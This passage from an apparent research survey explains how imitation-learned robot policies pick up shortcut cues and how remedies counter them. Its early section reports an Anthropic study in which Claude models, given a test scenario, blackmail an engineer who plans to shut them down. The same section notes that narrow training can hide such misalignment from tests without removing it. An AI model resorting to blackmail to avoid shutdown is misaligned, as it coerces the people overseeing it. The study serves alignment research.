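Deleting an unwanted trait can also weaken a wanted one. GRAFT, another method in the comparison, sends the updates from harmful examples to separate parameters and removes those parameters before release. It leaked less in most tests, but one model trained with it showed the wanted trait, historical background in answers about extreme sports, only 13% of the time, compared with 89% for the untypeable token.

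Despite these limits, AI companies already use inoculation. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic has applied it in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Demonstrations that include reasons

A model that learns to act well in one kind of situation may not act well in others, even if every demonstration was correct. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using tests that give a model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut the model down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

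The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing to misbehave in very similar situations, but the misbehaviour rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new answers under additional system instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its ethics and values, and removed those instructions before training. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. This method is roughly the reverse of inoculation, because the instruction shapes the demonstrations but is missing from the training prompts, so the model learns to show the behaviour without being asked.

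These figures overstated the underlying change. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, which covered other situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes the test less able to detect misalignment while doing little to reduce misalignment in general. The later Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on cases of this kind, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on such cases.

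Training on advice about ethical dilemmas generalised further than training on cases similar to the test. In the advice dataset, a user faces a dilemma and the model explains how to handle it, without acting itself. Three million tokens of these conversations improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and also gave the best overall audit result.

In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without this step, the misalignment rate after training was 19% instead of about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues think the advice data works because it teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. That is plausible, but the data also differed from the test-like cases in topic, format and preparation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect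 of giving reasons.

Changing a model's expectations about AI systems also helped. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its good behaviour was tied to that name.

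The experiments used older models, and their best results may not be typical. Seven months later, in December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, for another Anthropic team, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey added that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

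## Which data and training objectives make the intended goal more likely?

Suppose the kitchen operators had turned the lamp on for every drawer run and off for every stove run. The developers could record a thousand more demonstrations that follow this pattern, or just ten that reverse it: five stove runs with the lamp on and five drawer runs with it off.

An instruction-following policy gives probability 0.99 to the instructed destination, while a lamp-following policy gives 0.99 to the destination the lamp indicates. In each of the thousand runs, both policies give the operator's choice the same probability, so these runs provide no evidence about which policy is right. In each of the ten runs, the instruction-following policy gives the operator's choice 0.99 and the lamp-following policy gives it 0.01. Over all ten, the evidence favours the instruction-following policy by a factor of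 99¹⁰, or about 10²⁰.

Recording the thousand runs as well would weaken the training signal, because cloning minimises the average loss. If the developers add only the ten runs to the original hundred, the lamp-following policy's average loss at the step where the routes divide is 0.42 higher. If they also add the thousand, the difference falls to 0.04.

The ten runs also need to vary in other ways. If the operators record them all on one morning with a red towel on the counter, the policy could learn to follow the instruction when the towel is in view and the lamp when it isn't.

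### Why large robot datasets contain shortcuts

More data reduces shortcut learning only when it adds the relevant variation, as Gerigk and colleagues note, and even very large collections may lack it. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes from many separate projects. Each project used its own rooms, cameras and tasks, and only 165 of the collection's 182,158 tasks appear in more than one sub-dataset. A policy can therefore often guess the task from the background. In a simulator, three policies trained on the collection picked up a Coke can when told to put a spoon on a towel.

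To analyse this, Xing and colleagues write u for the features that should determine the action, such as the instruction and the object's position, and v for irrelevant ones, such as the camera angle. They measure the link between them as

2 × I(u; v) / (H(u) + H(v)),

which is 0 if u and v are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Suppose two equally large sub-datasets have no values of u or v in common, and u and v are independent within each. The measure then equals

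4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of the entropies of u and v within both sub-datasets, in bits. If the kitchen's evening recordings contain only drawer runs with the lamp on, and its daytime recordings only stove runs with the lamp off, C is 0 and the link is perfect. With four equally common tasks and four equally common lighting levels in each half, C is 8 and the measure falls to 1/3.

However, I(u; v) is still 1 bit in this example, because the lighting reveals which half a recording comes from. Variety within separate sub-datasets makes the link a smaller part of the data but doesn't break it. Breaking it requires overlap, such as the same task recorded under both kinds of lighting. Xing and colleagues prove an upper limit on the measure that falls as overlap increases.

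They tested both factors on LIBERO's Spatial tasks. Each training set had two parts, each pairing one range of camera angles with one set of object positions, and the tests swapped the pairs. The researchers widened the range of angles within each part, moved the two ranges closer together, and varied the number and layout of the positions. More diversity within the parts and less separation between them both reduced shortcuts. All three models went from relying completely on the camera angle, with no successes, to succeeding in some of the swapped tests. They stopped following the shortcut before they learned to do the task. However, more varied object positions didn't help a diffusion policy that received no instructions.

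More diversity can also make a policy worse if the variation is linked to the task. When the number of camera angles increased from two to ten but each task had its own angle, the success of MiniVLA, a small VLA, on swapped pairs fell to zero. Real projects can create such links by accident. In one part of Open X-Embodiment, the people in the background moved over the course of the recordings as the tasks changed, so the background became a clue to the task.

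Xing and colleagues then fine-tuned π0 on a real arm, using recordings of one object from one camera and another object from a second camera. The table shows how the policy performed when they swapped the cameras. The shortcut score is a human rating of how far the policy carried out the task paired with that camera in training.

| Training data | Shortcut score | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Each object from its own camera | 0.6 | 20% |
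| The same, plus a third object from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| The same two objects, plus synthetic views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object helped even though nobody had recorded the original two from the swapped cameras. Operators in the kitchen might likewise weaken the lamp's influence by recording an unrelated task, such as putting a cup on a shelf, with the lamp both on and off. This method is less direct than recording the crossed runs, and the evidence for it comes from one small experiment.

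Xing and colleagues think controlled variation in the training data helps explain why newer policies such as π0.5 generalise better. But a policy pretrained this way can still learn a shortcut during fine-tuning. After Gerigk and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on two tasks with linked cues, it took the camera shortcut in every crossed episode.

### Adding the choices that nobody recorded

In most recordings, each scene comes with one instruction and one course of action. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, add alternatives after the fact:

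1. Software divides each recording into simple movements, such as "turn left" or "go forward".
2. At the points where one movement ends and another begins, a vision-language model suggests a different instruction that the robot could have followed from there, along with the simple movement it would require.
3. A separate policy, trained only to carry out simple movements, generates the matching actions.
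4. The developers add the new instruction and actions to the training data, paired with the original image.

In the kitchen, the method could take the moment in a drawer run when the arm is holding the bowl, add the instruction "put the bowl on the stove" and generate a movement towards the stove. The lamp is still on in the image, so this is a crossed example. It also breaks the link with every other cue in the scene, so the developers don't have to know which cue was misleading.

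Glossop and colleagues explain the benefit with the quantity that limited how much an instruction can add, the mutual information between action and instruction for a known scene. They show that it is at least

H(m | o) − H(m | ℓ, o),

where m is the simple movement, o the observation and ℓ the instruction. If four movements are equally common in the data for each scene, and the instruction always determines which one is right, this lower limit is 2 bits. In recordings where the scene settles the movement, it is zero.

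The added data improved a wheeled robot's success by 27% (presumably percentage points, since the success rate roughly doubled) in tests on 27 instructions, such as "move along the wall on the left", in offices, a kitchen and a park. It also doubled a robot arm's success rate in scenes with distracting objects, but made little difference in scenes without them, as expected if those scenes already made the task clear. The ordinary policy often wavered between two plausible actions, such as putting something in a pot and putting it on a cloth.

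The gains came even though human judges rated only about 70% of the counterfactual labels correct, and some of the generated movements would probably have caused a collision. The method also doesn't generate images of what would happen next, so the training data shows how to begin an alternative movement but not how to continue it. That may be one reason success fell from 63% to 37% when a person walked in front of the robot.

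Counterfactual labels also can't add arrangements that are missing from the images. If the stove is in the same place in every image, each new example fits "go to the stove" and "go to the stove's usual place" equally well.

*PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit. A cue and the right evidence may always occur together, as the lamp and the instruction did, or the decision itself may never vary. For example, if the gripper always lifts after closing, the recordings never show it reopening after it closes on empty air. Relabelling can't supply that response, so someone has to record it.

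One method makes three changes to the training data for π0.5. It inserts distracting objects into the wrist camera's images without changing the correct action, describes each movement in more detail, and adds pieces of random or failed runs labelled with what the robot actually did. Together these changes raised success on 50 real pick-and-place cases from 42% to 84%, whereas adding noise to the inputs or dropping parts of them gave 44%. With the inserted distractors alone, a nearby object diverted the arm 36% of the time instead of 68%, but the arm lifted after an empty grasp almost as often as before. Adding only the random and failed pieces reduced the rate of lifting after an empty grasp from 82% to 44%.

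Success rates can rise while a policy still relies on the wrong cue, so Liu and colleagues also score how its predicted actions respond to edited inputs. Let R be how much the action changes when it shouldn't, and S the share of a required change that the policy actually makes. The score is

2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R).

A policy that ignores its instructions never changes its action needlessly, so R is 0, but S and the score are also 0. The three data changes raised the score for edited instructions from 0.24 to 0.57, which is still far from 1. Developers can calculate the score without running the robot, but they need expert recordings of the correct response to each required change.

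### Training on the worst case

Other remedies keep the same recordings but change the training objective. LangForce rewards actions that reveal the instruction, while task scrubbing makes the task harder to infer from the image. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) makes the network's predictions of what comes next depend less on visual appearance. With this change, performance on LIBERO-Plus fell less on average when the camera, lighting or background changed.

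In reinforcement learning, developers can also change which situations count most. Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which is in the corner in 99% of training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner misses the cheese in at most 1% of mazes, so its average reward is at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training can stop within 0.02 of the best, it may produce this mouse. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves more generally that when environments that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended goal are rare enough, a policy that pursues the proxy can count as almost optimal in training and still fail badly in use.

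Minimax regret training instead measures a policy by its regret, which is the best achievable reward in an environment minus the reward the policy earns there. An adversary chooses the environments where regret is highest, and the policy trains on those. The mouse that runs to the corner has a regret of 1 in any maze where it could have reached the cheese and didn't. The adversary keeps choosing these mazes, however rare they are, until the mouse goes to the cheese.

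The proof covers any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable. If the policy can observe the whole environment, its average reward is then within ε of the best possible for any mixture of the available environments it meets in use. Measuring regret instead of low reward matters because some mazes have no route to the cheese. An adversary that looked for low reward would choose those mazes, and the mouse would learn nothing from them.

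The practical algorithms, which the paper tested in three grid games, fall short of this guarantee. Ordinary training on random levels produced the wrong goal until revealing levels made up about 10% of training in two of the games and 1% in the third. In CoinRun, random coins in 2% of levels had been enough. The regret-based methods usually needed fewer revealing levels, and in the game with cheese in the corner they all learned the right goal at 1%. But they start from randomly generated levels, so they can miss revealing levels that are very rare. One method also edits the levels it has found, so it could learn the right goal even when the original set contained no revealing levels, but only if the edits could create them.

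The algorithms also have to estimate regret. The standard estimate compares a policy's current reward in a level with the highest it has earned there. In a version of Keys and Chests, high rewards were hard to reach by chance in the revealing levels, so the estimated regret was too low and the method that edits levels did worse than ordinary training. When the researchers calculated the best possible reward exactly, that method learned the right goal whenever the original set contained any revealing levels, even if they made up only one in 100,000.

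Cloning has neither the reward nor the simulator that this training requires. The closest equivalent would be to sort the recordings into groups and minimise the loss on the group where it is highest. Ten of the original kitchen recordings break the pattern. At the step where the routes divide, the policy that gives the lamp's destination a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 2.3 on those ten runs, seven times its average over all runs. To form the right groups, the developers would have to suspect that the policy relies on the lamp, and they couldn't form them at all if every run followed the pattern.

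### Finding out what the training data left open

Two earlier methods try to identify the ambiguity itself. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on *CoinRun* levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then let it explore 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without rewards. Their algorithm compared the new images with the old ones and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at one typical image for each and chose the coin function, which was then used to train the agent.

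The table shows how often each agent got the coin in 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Coins reached |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Pursues the average of both reward functions | 65.4% |
| Pursues the function the person chose | 71.7% |

A single human choice therefore added about six percentage points. Before that choice, the method needed unlabelled examples that distinguished the two goals. The algorithm that finds the candidate goals is also proprietary, so others can't easily check how it works or whether it finds the right candidates elsewhere.

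In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) paused a maze agent's training two-thirds of the way through, gave GPT-4 text descriptions of the agent's runs and asked how the set-up might fail. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the cheese and its location were impossible to tell apart. The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places and had GPT-4 choose the better run in each of 1,800 pairs. They trained a reward model on these choices and used it for the rest of the agent's training, in the original mazes.

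The researchers varied the size of the region where the cheese could appear in training. For seven of these sizes, the agent found the cheese in new places more often with the new reward. The new reward made no difference with the smallest region, where the cheese was always in the corner, so reaching the cheese and reaching the corner required the same route. GPT-4's suggestion to vary the cheese's position might have been more useful for choosing new training mazes, but the researchers deliberately studied the case where developers can't change the mazes.

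Developers might also predict the learned goal from the training process. Brown and Young developed a method for this and found that it fitted the behaviour of agents from over 100 training pipelines, each tested in more than 250 new environments. Their agents were trained with reinforcement learning, so it isn't clear how well the method would work for policies trained by behavioural cloning.

### Asking when the hypotheses disagree

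A policy could also leave the ambiguity unresolved until it matters, and then ask. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, take this approach with their imitator for environments that never reset. It considers many models of the demonstrator and gives each a weight, which it updates whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step it takes the following actions:

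1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a small fraction α of the total weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it.
3. It acts with those probabilities and uses whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose the kitchen arm has two equally weighted models. One gives 0.98 to the instructed destination, and the other gives 0.98 to the destination indicated by the lamp. If the instruction is "stove" and the lamp is off, both models give the stove 0.98, and the arm goes there without asking. If the lamp is on, the lowest probability from either model is 0.02 for the stove and 0.02 for the drawer, so the arm asks with the remaining probability of 0.96. Each time the operator chooses the stove, the odds in favour of the instruction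 model rise by a factor of 49. With α = 0.001, two such answers eliminate the lamp model, and the arm stops asking.

The imitator converges to the demonstrator's behaviour, and its probability of asking falls towards zero over time. The chance that it ever discards the true model is at most α/w, where w is that model's initial weight. In this example, the bound is 0.2%. While the imitator keeps the true model, events that would be extremely unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator, so it doesn't need to learn from dangerous mistakes.

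In a simulated travel agency with about half a million models, the imitator recommended restaurants to demanding clients. Over 32,768 steps, roughly 12,000 of which required a recommendation, it asked about 487 times, and no client left in 20 runs. The theorem is far too loose to predict this. With equal starting weights, it limits the sum of the cubed asking probabilities to about 10⁵⁰, although the sum can't exceed the number of steps.

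The guarantee has three main conditions:

- The true demonstrator must be among the models. If every model follows the lamp, they never disagree about it and the arm never asks.
- Developers must set α well below the true model's initial weight, which they usually don't know.
- The environment must respond in the same way to an action whoever chose it.

Some assumption about how the mentor behaves is unavoidable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general an algorithm must either keep asking for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour belongs to a learnable class, both the rate of asking and the shortfall from the mentor's performance can approach zero.

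A related method in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) acts on its own when the situation is close to ones it has already asked about, and otherwise asks for help. The measure of closeness is therefore critical. An evening kitchen looks much the same whichever instruction the arm has received, so a measure based mainly on the image would treat a new combination of scene and instruction as familiar.

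### Why a confident policy may not ask

Neural policies don't usually come with a list of rival hypotheses, so *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses simpler signals to decide when an agent should ask for help. A CoinRun agent that had learned to run right could ask a second agent, trained with coins in random places, to choose its next action. In one group of tests, it asked when its action probabilities showed high uncertainty.

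Asking improved the policy's results, but it asked mostly at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. A policy that pursues a proxy would be expected to do this. Running right is still a clear choice for it beside a misplaced coin, so its action probabilities show little doubt. Similarly, a kitchen arm that assigns a probability of 0.98 to the lamp's destination is just as certain when the instruction names a different one. Cohen and colleagues' imitator would ask in that situation because it compares several models, whereas these tests measured the uncertainty of only one.

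Trinh and colleagues also had the agent ask for help when a detector flagged an unusual observation. This worked better than asking when the agent was uncertain, especially when the detector used the agent's internal features. But asking at random times worked about as well as using the detector and clearly better than asking when uncertain, probably because random requests often came before the agent had passed the coin.

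To see how much better the timing could be, they trained controllers directly in the test levels to decide when to ask. A controller given the screen asked at 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. One given only the agent's internal features asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%), and tended to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were. This suggests that the agent's features contained little or no information about the coin. If so, no rule based on those features alone could detect that the coin had moved.

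*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended these tests to 23 methods in 19 environments. No method was consistently best, and a large gap remained between them and controllers trained in the test conditions with the expert available.

### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | Must developers know which feature will come apart? | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
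| Recording crossed demonstrations | Yes | Operators who can set up the scene |
| Counterfactual labels | No | A model that suggests instructions and a policy that supplies simple movements |
| Minimax regret | No | A reward and a simulator that can produce revealing environments |
| Several reward hypotheses | No | Unlabelled examples where the goals differ, a person to choose, and further training |
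| Language-model feedback | No, if the model can identify it | A simulator, and training environments where the goals sometimes differ |
| Asking when hypotheses disagree | No, if one hypothesis is right | An expert who is available during use |

If the developers of the kitchen arm already suspect the lamp, ten crossed recordings are probably the easiest remedy. If they don't know which cue to suspect, counterfactual labels cover all the cues in the recorded scenes, but the arm could still learn to associate "stove" with a fixed place. Preventing that requires moving the stove, either for new recordings or in a simulator. An operator could also correct the arm the first time it encounters a stove in a new place, as in DAgger, but if the arm has to trigger the correction itself, it needs some signal that the old place is no longer right.
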